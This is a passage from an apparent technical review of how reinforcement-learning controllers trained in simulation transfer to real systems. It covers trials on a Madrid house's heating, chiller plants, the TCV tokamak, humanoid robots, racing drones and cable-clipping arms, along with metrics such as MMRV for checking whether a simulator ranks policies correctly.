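One of the newest trials took place in the Madrid house for which Manjavacas and colleagues trained a heating controller. Every half hour, the controller set the temperature of the heating water and opened or closed the valve of each underfloor circuit. Its reward was

$$r = -0.75\,\frac{p}{\sqrt{1+d}} - 0.25\,c\,d$$

where $p$ is the heat pump's power after scaling and $d$ is the average number of degrees by which the rooms are outside their comfort bands. The scaling of the power and the factor $c$ bring the two terms to a similar size. Manjavacas and colleagues chose the weight of 0.75 because it had saved energy in preliminary tests without harming comfort.

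The square root makes energy count for less when the rooms are uncomfortable, so the policy heats them more readily. At high power, it can also make the reward higher for an uncomfortable house than for a comfortable one. If the scaled power $p$ is 2 and $c$ is 1, the reward is −1.5 when every room is comfortable but −1.31 when the rooms are one degree outside their bands. A policy might therefore gain by letting the rooms cool and then heating them hard. Whether it would do so depends on the scaling factors and the building, and nothing in the trial suggests that it did.

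The trial ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026. The water temperature stayed close to 34 °C, and the rooms stayed mostly within their comfort bands. The rooms often reached the upper limit, but the main violations, in the bathroom and dressing area, were brief and below 1 °C.

The excess heat came mainly from the sun. The ground floor has a large glass front, and rooms there kept warming after the controller had closed their valves. Manjavacas and colleagues name solar gains as one of the main differences between the Madrid house and its digital twin, because the interaction of sunshine with the building and the rest of the weather is hard to simulate. Underfloor heating makes such errors harder to correct, since a warm floor keeps releasing heat long after its valve closes. The controller received the current sunshine as an input, but no forecast. Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) also left solar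 gains out of the office simulator sbsim, described in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, and planned to add them before a live trial.

Manjavacas and colleagues describe the transfer as needing no fine-tuning. This is true in the sense that the final policy did no further learning in the house, but they had already used the house to correct the simulator and had retrained the policy:

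- Two of the simulated observations, diffuse solar radiation and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump, had no working counterpart in the house. They removed both and trained again.
- Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed substantially from the weather file. They changed the simulated weather to match, which improved the controller's performance in the house.
- Indoor humidity sometimes jumped because people showered and left the bathroom door open. They extended the building model to include bursts of moisture that spread to neighbouring rooms.

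The controller was rewarded only for temperature and energy, but Manjavacas and colleagues found that humidity was among the observations that most influenced its policy, along with indoor temperature and the time and date. Without the humidity correction, an open bathroom door could therefore have affected the heating.

Other differences remained. The valves received their commands through Wi-Fi relays, which are typically installed in a metal cabinet that weakens the signal. If a relay lost its connection, the valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision, half an hour later. Occupants can also disturb the control by readjusting the thermostat when the floor is slow to respond. The people in this house kept their comfort ranges constant for most of the trial, but Manjavacas and colleagues found it hard to get them to follow advice on using the system consistently.

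The mild weather made this an incomplete test. In simulation, one bedroom fell up to 2 °C below its comfort limit in the coldest months, and the trial included no such weather. The trial also began after 15 March, when the simulated heating season ends, so the policy had little or no training for that time of year. No conventional controller ran in the house for comparison. Manjavacas and colleagues say they established the savings in simulation, but the simulation results they present compare learning algorithms with one another. Since the water temperature hardly moved from 34 °C, a fixed setting with ordinary room thermostats might have done as well in those two weeks.

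### A building cooled through its concrete

A simpler simulator was enough for a building with a thermally activated system, in which water pipes heat or cool the concrete structure. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, 2024) trained the policy on a resistance-capacitance model, the same type used for the heated room, and then ran the policy in the real building. According to Manjavacas and colleagues, the controller set the temperature of the water supply.

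Over a two-month cooling season, Silvestri and colleagues compared the policy with the best of the building's rule-based controllers and found that it improved indoor temperature control by 68% without using more energy. This is better evidence than the Madrid trial provides, because the trial included a real competitor and lasted nearly five times as long. However, the percentage doesn't show how uncomfortable the building was under the old rules, and if the temperature was rarely wrong, a 68% improvement would be hard to notice.

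Their later work, *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls* (2025), first trains the policy to imitate an existing controller. It compares the learned policy with a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard method that reacts to the current temperature error and its accumulated total. The PI controller kept the temperature within its limits better than the learned policy did but used 45% more energy. Either could score higher, depending on how the reward weighs discomfort against energy use.

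### Two cooling plants without a simulator

The best-known energy savings from a real trial come from Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. They controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant produces cold water for air conditioning and gets rid of the heat through cooling towers. The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so they trained the controller on the plants' own records and on data it produced while running. They list direct transfer from simulation as possible future work. The trial is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning on real equipment, but not about sim-to-real transfer.

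Every five minutes, the controller received 50 measurements, selected from 176, and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which equipment to run. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The team treated comfort and safety as constraints, 59 on the actions and 24 on later measurements, because they found it very hard to get building managers to quantify how bad a violation would be.

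A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained measurements that would follow from each possible action. The controller generated up to 100,000 permitted actions, discarded those that seemed likely to break a constraint, and usually chose

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\big(-\mu_E(a) - \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\big)$$

where $\mu_E$ is the average predicted energy use and $\sigma_E$ is the disagreement among the networks. Occasionally it favoured actions with high disagreement instead, in order to gather informative data. The team retrained the networks every day.

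The penalty on disagreement counteracts the optimizer's curse, which is strong when a controller compares up to 100,000 actions. Subtracting $\alpha\sigma_E$ makes the controller less likely to choose an action only because the networks' predictions for it are unreliable.

Even so, the networks' predictions at first did not depend on the actions. The old controller followed fixed rules and had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict its energy use well from the weather and the building's cooling load alone. Their average prediction error was low, but they were useless for choosing between actions. The team found the fault by writing tests based on known relationships. One such relationship is that running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when the cooling load is low and saves energy when it is high. The team then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them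 only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one.

The plants also changed during the trial. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and recover when cleaned, and temperature sensors drift until recalibrated. The controller learned to compensate for some of the sensor errors. A policy trained once in a simulator could do this only if its training had included such errors.

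Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and Trane's rules running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each change, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and met the constraints about as often as the rules did. In some situations it ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which increased the towers' energy use but reduced the chillers' by more.

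The result came from both the learned controller and hand-written rules. A chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote rules for the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the learned controller. They couldn't measure how much each part contributed, because every comparison would have required another long trial.

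### Setpoints or direct control

In their review of building control, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish controllers that choose setpoints for conventional equipment to maintain from those that replace the equipment's own control loop. The chiller plants used the first arrangement, which makes transfer easier. In the heated room, if a policy sends a thermostat the setpoint 20 °C, the room reaches 20 °C whether the thermal resistance is 5 K/kW or 4, provided the heat pump is powerful enough. If the policy instead orders 4 kW of heat, the room reaches 20 °C in the first case and 16 °C in the second. The thermostat corrects for the simulator's error, although the heating bill is still higher than predicted.

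Direct control leaves the policy to deal with such errors itself. The most demanding example among energy systems is in nuclear fusion research.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. Elongated plasmas hold their heat better but are unstable and can hit the wall within milliseconds. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the policy, which set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

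The observations were 92 magnetic and electrical measurements plus the desired current, position and shape of the plasma. No sensor measures the shape directly. Conventional controllers estimate it in a separate calculation, but the policy had to infer what it needed from the raw measurements. The reward compared the simulated plasma with the targets, which was possible because the true shape was available in the simulator. The critic used in training was a large network with memory, while the policy was small enough to respond within a tenth of a millisecond.

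Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, report that their simulator took about two seconds per step, so simulating one second of plasma took over five hours. Even with 1,000 copies of the simulator running at once, some tasks took days or weeks to train. Splitting a long experiment into three shorter sections and practising them in parallel cut one training run from about 40 hours to 10, with no visible loss of quality on the TCV tokamak.

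Degrave and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to several parts of the training. They modelled delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets, and varied the plasma's pressure, current profile and electrical resistance over ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also penalised the policy for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, and ended the episode when it did, a method they call "learned-region avoidance".

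This method directly addresses simulator exploitation. In the heated room with the mistyped efficiency table, suppose nobody had measured the heat pump at full power. A large enough penalty on full power would have led the policy to heat steadily, at 40 cents an hour in the real house, instead of following the alternating pattern that cost 48. The engineer would have needed to know only that the table was doubtful at full power, not the correct efficiency. However, the penalty also steers the policy away from any good behaviour in the doubtful region, and the method doesn't protect against errors that nobody suspects.

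In the basic test on TCV, the policy changed the plasma's current, shape and position in a planned sequence. The average error was 0.75 cm in shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in current, well within the targets of 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes. Other policies produced several shapes of interest to researchers, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel throughout the 200-millisecond test. Degrave and colleagues judged the policies by these targets rather than against a conventional controller running the same experiments. They concede that existing methods could probably also have held the two plasmas, but only after much more design work.

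A year later, Tracey and colleagues tried to make the control more precise by using a stricter reward. The original reward was at its maximum for shape errors of 0.5 cm or less and almost zero beyond 5 cm. The new one reached its maximum only when the shape error was zero, and was almost zero beyond 2.5 cm. They then tested the policies on holding a simple plasma shape for one second.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
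|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| New training software, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| New training software, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it from 0.70 to 0.86 on the real machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy was less robust to this. The error started low and grew during the experiment, which fits their explanation. But each figure from the real machine comes from a single experiment, so the increase may be due to chance.

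The stricter reward did help with a harder task, a "snowflake" plasma. The boundary of such a plasma crosses itself at two nearby points, which spreads the escaping heat over a larger area of the wall. Training with the strict reward from the start usually failed, because the policy rarely got close enough to the target to earn anything. The overall reward also depended mostly on the worst of several component scores:

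$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

With equal weights $w_i$ and $\alpha$ = −5, component scores $x_i$ of 1 and 0.2 give a reward of 0.21, although their average is 0.6. So a policy that can't yet place the crossing points gets almost no reward for doing everything else well. Training with the original reward first and then the strict one solved this problem.

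On TCV, the average error in the position of the crossing points fell from 3.66 cm with the 2022 policy to 1.74 cm with the new one. In simulation it fell from 3.46 to 0.27 cm, so the gap between simulation and TCV grew from 0.2 to about 1.5 cm even though the new policy was more accurate in both. About 0.58 seconds after the handover, the plasma began to oscillate vertically and the policy lost control of it. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before that.

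### A newer plasma controller, tested only in simulation

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, later used reinforcement learning against a different kind of instability on another tokamak, DIII-D in the United States. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in a simulation of a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. That policy has not yet run on a device.

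The policy controls both the heat energy stored in the plasma and the safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring and is related to stability. Every half second, it observes both quantities, their targets and the latest settings for the plasma current, the heating power and the plasma's elongation, then adjusts those three settings. The reward multiplies a score for each quantity, so it is high only when both are close to their targets. The policy brought both within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 simulated tests.

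Most of the failures occurred when the energy target was high and the plasma current and heating power had reached their limits. The policy then usually kept the energy on target while the safety factor drifted. Choi and colleagues trace this to how the reward scales the two errors. For example, with targets of 400 megajoules and a safety factor of 3, a 5% error lowers the reward by 15% if it is in the energy and by 11% if it is in the safety factor.

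To imitate the move to a real device, they ran the policy on two versions of the simulator with different physics for heat transport and different plasma conditions. The typical error rose from 3.2% to 5.3% in one version and 4.3% in the other. This is a useful test of robustness, but all the versions share simplifications, such as having no delays in the coils and heating equipment and no random noise in the measurements. The reported policy also comes from a single training run.

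Another test added a constant error of up to 50 megajoules to the energy measurement. The policy changed its settings until the faulty reading was back near the target of 270 megajoules. Choi and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the policy responds to measurements instead of replaying memorised settings. But with 50 megajoules added, the reading settled at about 273, so the true energy was about 223, or 17% below the target. The policy's correction had moved the true energy away from the target, as happened with the heated room's faulty thermometer.

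### Do the savings depend on weak baselines?

A percentage saving depends on the controller used for comparison. One review cited by Ullah and colleagues found reported data-centre savings of 2% to 89% for machine learning and 5% to 90% for simple rules of thumb. Ranges this wide can't show which method is better. Ullah and colleagues also collected reinforcement learning studies of cooling, which report savings of about 7% to 27%. They attribute the higher figures elsewhere to weaker baselines and to measuring a smaller part of the facility.

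| Real system | Trained on | Length of trial | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid house | Detailed building simulator | 13 days | Nothing in the house |
| Building with cooled concrete | Simple thermal model | Two months | Best rule-based controller |
| Two chiller plants | Plant data | Three months each | Tuned rules, on alternate days |
| Industrial heating network | Calibrated simulator | Three days per controller | Existing rules |
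| TCV tokamak | Plasma simulator | Up to about two seconds per experiment | Accuracy targets, earlier policies |

The chiller trial has the strongest baseline. Trane's engineers improved the existing rules while preparing the plants for the experiment, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. But some of those extra savings would come from better rules, which an owner could adopt without reinforcement learning. The measured savings also cover only the chiller plant. If a plant accounted for 30% of a building's electricity, a 13% saving there would reduce the building's total by about 4%.

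In Li and Zhang's office simulator, the learned policy beat the building's fixed schedule but lost to a controller that left both temperatures at their minimum. None of the reports on the real building trials described here includes a comparison with a controller this simple. At the chiller plants, such a controller could have held the best fixed settings for the season.

How long a trial must run depends on the size of the saving and how much energy use varies. If daily use varies by 10% around its average, it takes about 10 days under each controller to distinguish a 9% saving from chance. If it varies by 30%, it takes about 90 days under each controller, but alternating them daily for three months gives each only about 45. This is why Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and load, which removes much of the variation.

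The trial on the industrial heating network, where the learned controller lost to the existing rules, ran each controller for only three days. Their operating costs differed by less than 4%. With 10% daily variation, confirming a difference that small would take about 60 days per controller, so three days was too short to tell which was cheaper. Short trials can therefore make a learned controller look worse as well as better. The learned controller's much larger shortfall below the target temperature is harder to attribute to chance.

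Alternating controllers is also harder in a house than in a chiller plant, because the floor stores heat supplied under one controller and releases it under the next. Manjavacas and colleagues give this as a reason for not testing a baseline. In the heated room, 82% of any temperature difference left by the previous controller would remain after two hours, and 9% after a day. A fair comparison could switch controllers weekly and discard the first day or two after each switch, but it would need most of a winter.

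Even a long trial may not represent the whole year. The chiller plants saved more in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather the equipment ran close to its maximum, which left the controller fewer choices. The 9% and 13% savings are therefore specific to the months of the trials, and a plant in a hotter climate would probably save less.

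## Why do some robot skills transfer from simulation better than others?

A robot trial usually takes seconds or minutes, not months, so there is much more hardware evidence for robots than for energy systems. Walking and flying policies now often run on real robots straight from the simulator, while policies for handling objects tend to fail more often and need more help. The table compares the three skills, using rough tolerances that depend on the task.

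| | Walking | Drone racing | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator must get right | Motors, friction, foot contact | Thrust, drag, battery, delays | Contact forces, the shape of soft objects |
| Tolerable position error | Centimetres | Tens of centimetres | Often millimetres |
| Sensors supply | Joint angles, rotation and acceleration, but not speed over the ground | Images and acceleration, from which software estimates position | The arm's joint angles, but only a partial view of the object |
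| Success as a reward | Match a commanded speed without falling | Get closer to the next gate | Simple for "cable in clip", hard for "shirt neatly folded" |

### Walking

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. Fast training is useful because engineers usually have to correct the simulator and retrain several times.

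Rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, but theirs has fewer than ten. The main ones reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Others reward it for lifting its feet to a suitable height and for every simulation step it stays up. The rest penalise a tilted torso, extreme joint positions, crossed or badly angled feet, and abrupt changes in the policy's commands. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer, which makes walking easier to discover.

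A discount factor of 0.97 helped with walking, while 0.99 worked better for copying recorded human movements such as a dance. By the usual rule of thumb, these correspond to planning horizons of about 33 and 100 steps. Walking apparently needs little planning ahead, and the shorter horizon also limits how far a simulator's errors can accumulate in the return.

To prepare the policies for hardware, Seo and colleagues randomised the ground, friction, mass, motor control settings and delays, and pushed the simulated robots every 5 to 10 seconds. On a real G1, policies trained with the same method lifted a box and performed a dance of more than two minutes. Demonstrations like these show that a policy can work on a real robot, but they don't measure how often it does. SOLO, the humanoid controller with a depth camera, succeeded in 69 of 70 real trials.

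Walking transfers well from simulation because a robot mostly touches the world with its feet, and each step can correct the last one. A foot that lands slightly early disturbs the robot much as a push does, and training includes many pushes. But ANYmal fell without a good actuator model, and in SOLO's tests on stepping stones, a few extra centimetres of error in the ground map made failure almost certain.

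The reward for walking is easy to write only because the simulator supplies the robot's speed. A real humanoid can't determine its speed without motion capture or a carefully calibrated estimate. To make training on the real robot possible, *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) uses a reward that needs only the robot's inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

In simulation, their method learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience, which is short enough to collect on one real robot. The 15 minutes that Seo and colleagues report, by contrast, is computing time, during which thousands of simulated robots practise at once. Stiffer joint control and training data mirrored from left to right cut falls during training by 81%. Without them, learning took more than an hour. Fewer falls would matter even more on hardware, where each fall can break something.

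### Training a racing drone

A drone in flight normally touches nothing, so its simulator can leave out contact forces. But at racing speed, the airflow becomes hard to model and the camera images blur. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how both problems were dealt with in Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions using only its own sensors and computer.

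Swift's policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four repeat the previous action. The policy outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a standard flight controller converts into motor commands. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated that flight controller closely enough to predict its motor commands to within 1%. They also modelled the battery, because the motors turn more slowly as its voltage drops.

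The reward is

$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2\,e^{\lambda_3 \delta^4} + r^{\text{cmd}}_t - r^{\text{crash}}_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate and $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's direction and that gate. The first term rewards progress, and a drone that turns back loses what it had gained, so it can't collect reward by circling as the simulated bicycle did. In an episode of fixed length, a faster drone covers more distance and earns more. The second term rewards keeping the gate in view, which makes the position estimate more accurate. The term $r^{\text{cmd}}$ encourages smooth commands, and $r^{\text{crash}}$ subtracts 5 points for a crash and ends the episode.

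Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on a workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, with a motion-capture system supplying the drone's exact position. They found two kinds of error in the recordings. The onboard position estimate drifted differently from flight to flight, so they fitted a statistical model that generates a plausible new drift each time. The errors in the simulated acceleration were largely repeatable, so they estimated them by averaging the errors at the five most similar moments in the recordings. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. A second round of recording and training brought almost no further improvement.

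Simulated tests compared Swift's method with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed route. All of them completed the track under ideal conditions. Once the simulation included realistic airflow or realistic position errors, none of the alternatives could finish a lap, while Swift's method still succeeded. The alternatives improved when given the same data on position errors, but only Swift's method finished reliably.

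### Races against human champions

Swift raced three human champions on a track of seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. An evenly matched drone would do at least that well about a fifth of the time, so the score alone doesn't prove that Swift was better. Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

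The comparison wasn't entirely even. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had an inertial sensor, whereas a pilot on the ground can't feel the drone's acceleration. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test of transfer because the organisers banned motion capture at every stage and allowed only one camera and an inertial sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology. Without motion capture, the Delft team couldn't measure position errors as Swift's designers had, so they relied on domain randomisation. For the policy that won the time trial, they varied most of the physical parameters by 40 to 50%.

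They also used the track to re-estimate the drone's camera angle, which kept changing with crashes and repairs. After each one, they flew a cautious policy around the track and adjusted the assumed angle until the gate positions expected from the drone's estimated position matched those in the images. In simulated tests, this recovered the angle to within one degree.

In the knockout tournament, the drone beat three human world champions. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a finishing time. Neither the drone nor its opponent recorded one in the final. The three pilots' fastest time in any other heat was 19.71 seconds.

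In the real flights, finishing times closely matched the simulated averages. The simulator predicted crash rates less accurately because it didn't model errors in estimating position from images. The policy that won the time trial completed five of seven flights. Both crashes happened when acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity, which corrupted the position estimate. The slowest and most reliable policy completed 88% of its 43 flights.

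Randomisation probably works better around an accurate model than around an idealised one, which may explain why it succeeded for MonoRace but failed in Swift's simulated tests. MonoRace's Delft simulator already included drag effects that the team had identified from fast flights, and its policy received a carefully tuned position estimate. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another drone whose designers could tune it without motion capture. The drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with motion capture and was competitive with a champion in one without.

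In the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim of South Korea beat the drone of the local team TII Racing by five heats to four. The drone clipped a gate in the last heat, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reports that the same team had flown the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds compared with 12.832 for the runner-up. A 5–4 score can't show who was the better racer, but the drone had clear weaknesses. A researcher on the losing team told Dajani that Kim could recover after a crash and the drone couldn't. She also said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones caused trouble.

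Swift and MonoRace both used a map of the gates, but teams in the AI Grand Prix contest didn't know exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes two approaches from the semi-final. A Kazakh drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through it carefully. It placed ninth out of 15 and reached the final.

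### Why a few millimetres matter

A 6-millimetre position error would hardly affect a drone flying through the 1.5-metre-wide racing gates used in Abu Dhabi, but it can ruin a grasp. Suppose a robot arm lowers its gripper to the table's estimated height, but the table is 6 millimetres higher. If the arm, gripper and table together give way by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons, the gripper presses on the table with 60 newtons, about the weight of 6 kilograms. A policy trained without this error may keep pushing until the robot's safety system stops it.

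Contact is also hard to simulate because it changes abruptly. A gripper 1 millimetre above an object exerts no force on it. A moment later the gripper may grip the object, tip it or push it away, depending on the friction at a few small contact points, which the gripper often hides from the camera. Soft objects add another difficulty because their shape can change. Six numbers are enough to describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a cable can bend anywhere along its length, and how it bends depends on its stiffness and on what happened to it before.

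One remedy is to change the robot instead of the simulator. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy that was trained to pick up objects in an ordinary simulator with rigid parts, then run on a real robot with a compliant gripper, which gives way under pressure. In the example above, an extra millimetre of give per newton in the gripper would reduce the force from 60 newtons to about 5.5.

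With the table raised by 6 millimetres, the real robot gave these results:

| Gripper | Attempts that achieved a lift | Attempts that triggered a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper. If so, chance could more easily explain the increase in lifts than the decrease in safety stops. The compliant gripper still failed to lift the object in more than a third of attempts. Even so, switching to it is attractive because it requires no new training and no better model of contact.

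### A simulator that runs alongside the robot

In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tackled pushing a cable into a series of U-shaped clips, a task that involves both contact and deformation. They modelled the cable as a chain of short rigid capsules connected by joints, rather than trying to simulate its material accurately. A spring pulls each joint towards a rest position, which makes the cable elastic. The rest position slowly moves towards the joint's current position, so the cable can also stay bent. This model is crude, but fast enough to run thousands of copies at once.

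They used reinforcement learning only for the difficult part. Conventional motion planning picks up the cable and carries it to a clip, and the learned policy then pushes it in. The policy observes four points on the cable just behind the gripper, the gripper's position and orientation, and the arm's joint angles. On the real robot, software estimates the four points from stereo camera images. The reward is

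$$r_t = e^{-c\,\lVert l_1 - h\rVert} + e^{-c\,\lVert l_2 - h\rVert} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{grasped}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$$

where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the two cable segments closest to the gripper, $h$ is the centre of the clip and $c$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The last two terms add a point each while the robot holds the cable and when the cable is in the clip.

SILO ("simulation in the loop") keeps the simulator running during the real task. At each step, the system copies the real arm's joint angles into the simulator, gets an action from the policy, and carries it out on the simulated arm. The resulting joint angles become the target for the real arm's controller. That controller therefore only has to reach a given position, rather than respond to the policy's commands exactly as the simulated one does. The simulated clips and table also block movements that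 would cause a collision.

Tao and colleagues compared SILO with published results from an earlier system that had learned from human demonstrations:

| Clips in sequence | SILO | Learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Two | 22 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Three | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

SILO took about 87 seconds for three clips, and the earlier system about 200. Tao and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't even, because SILO has access to the clips' positions. The earlier system can also replan and reshape the cable when something goes wrong. Without further training, SILO did equally well with an Ethernet cable and a charger cable, but succeeded in only 14 of 24 attempts with a thicker HDMI cable.

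In tests with a single clip and 20 difficult starting positions, a policy trained with little variation in the cable's starting position succeeded 5 times, and one trained with wide variation succeeded 15 times. Tao and colleagues also tried the usual approach of tuning the simulated controller to match the real one. This never succeeded with the same reward, but it succeeded 10 times after they added a penalty for touching the table or clip. Even careful tuning left an average error of half a degree per joint. An error of that size in the shoulder alone would move the gripper of an 80-centimetre arm by 7 millimetres.

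SILO has to stop and synchronise with a simulator at every step, so it works only for slow tasks and not for ones like drone racing.

### Should robots learn to handle objects from simulation or demonstrations?

SILO's results are relevant to a wider dispute about how robots should learn to handle objects. In imitation learning, a person guides the robot through a task many times, and the policy learns to copy the recorded actions. Alternatively, a policy can practise in a simulator, as walking and flying policies do.

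One reason to train robots in simulation is cost. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, notes that additional data cost almost nothing once engineers have built the simulated objects and tasks. The simulator also supplies exact positions, contacts and success signals. The survey combines six families of robot datasets into a collection of about 10,200 hours, some of it simulated. A simulator running 4,000 robots at real-time speed would match that total in about two and a half hours.

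Practice can also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. SILO's policy learned to angle the gripper and to swing the cable to one side of a clip, depending on how the cable was bent, although neither was rewarded directly. A simulator can supply plenty of failures and recoveries, which Ye and colleagues list among the data that are still scarce.

Supporters of demonstrations can argue that a simulator's errors are largest where handling objects is most difficult. A recording from a real robot reflects the true friction, deformation, delays and sensor noise, and the same robot can carry out the recorded actions directly. Demonstrations also avoid the need to write a reward. A person can show a robot how to fold a shirt without defining "neatly folded" in a formula or modeling the fabric. But every hour of data requires a robot, an operator and somebody to put the objects back. Tao and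 colleagues say that imitation learning typically needs thousands of demonstrations for specific tasks and cables.

Whether simulation or human demonstrations are the better starting point depends on the task. In a factory, engineers often know the parts and their positions and can define success precisely, so simulation looks better. A household robot meets far more kinds of objects than anyone is likely to model accurately, which favours demonstrations.

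Developers of large general-purpose robot models increasingly combine simulated and real data. A survey by Ye and colleagues finds that early models relied mainly on recordings from real robots, while recent ones also use simulation, videos of people, general images and text, and, less often, demonstrations that people record with handheld grippers. A video of a person has real physics but no robot actions, while a simulation has exact actions but approximate physics. The trend shows that developers find mixed data useful, but the survey still counts the choice of mixture among the field's open problems.

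## How can transfer be tested in advance and harm limited?

Engineers use a simulator to predict which of several trained policies is best and how well it will do on the real system. The first prediction can be correct even when the second is badly wrong. To check both, engineers run paired trials, in which the same policies perform the same task in simulation and in reality, as Kadian and colleagues did with their nine navigation policies.

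### Measuring whether a simulator ranks policies correctly

The usual summary of paired trials is the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, so a simulator that halves every score still gets a perfect correlation. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and there are $n$ policies without ties, it is

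$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Neither measure shows directly how much real performance would be lost by relying on a wrong ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), for which zero is ideal. For each policy, they take the largest real performance difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all policies.

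Suppose an engineer tests four policies in two simulators and on the real robot:

| | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Policy 2 | 45% | 25% | 65% |
| Policy 3 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Policy 4 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Average error of the simulated score | | 16 points | 10 points |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
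| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking, so the rank correlations are equal. Simulator A swaps policies 2 and 3, whose real success rates differ by 5 points, and its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05)/4. Simulator B swaps policies 1 and 2, whose real success rates differ by 35 points. On average, B's scores are closer than A's to the real success rates, but an engineer who trusted B would choose policy 2 and get a real success rate 35 points lower than with policy 1.

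### How well current simulators predict

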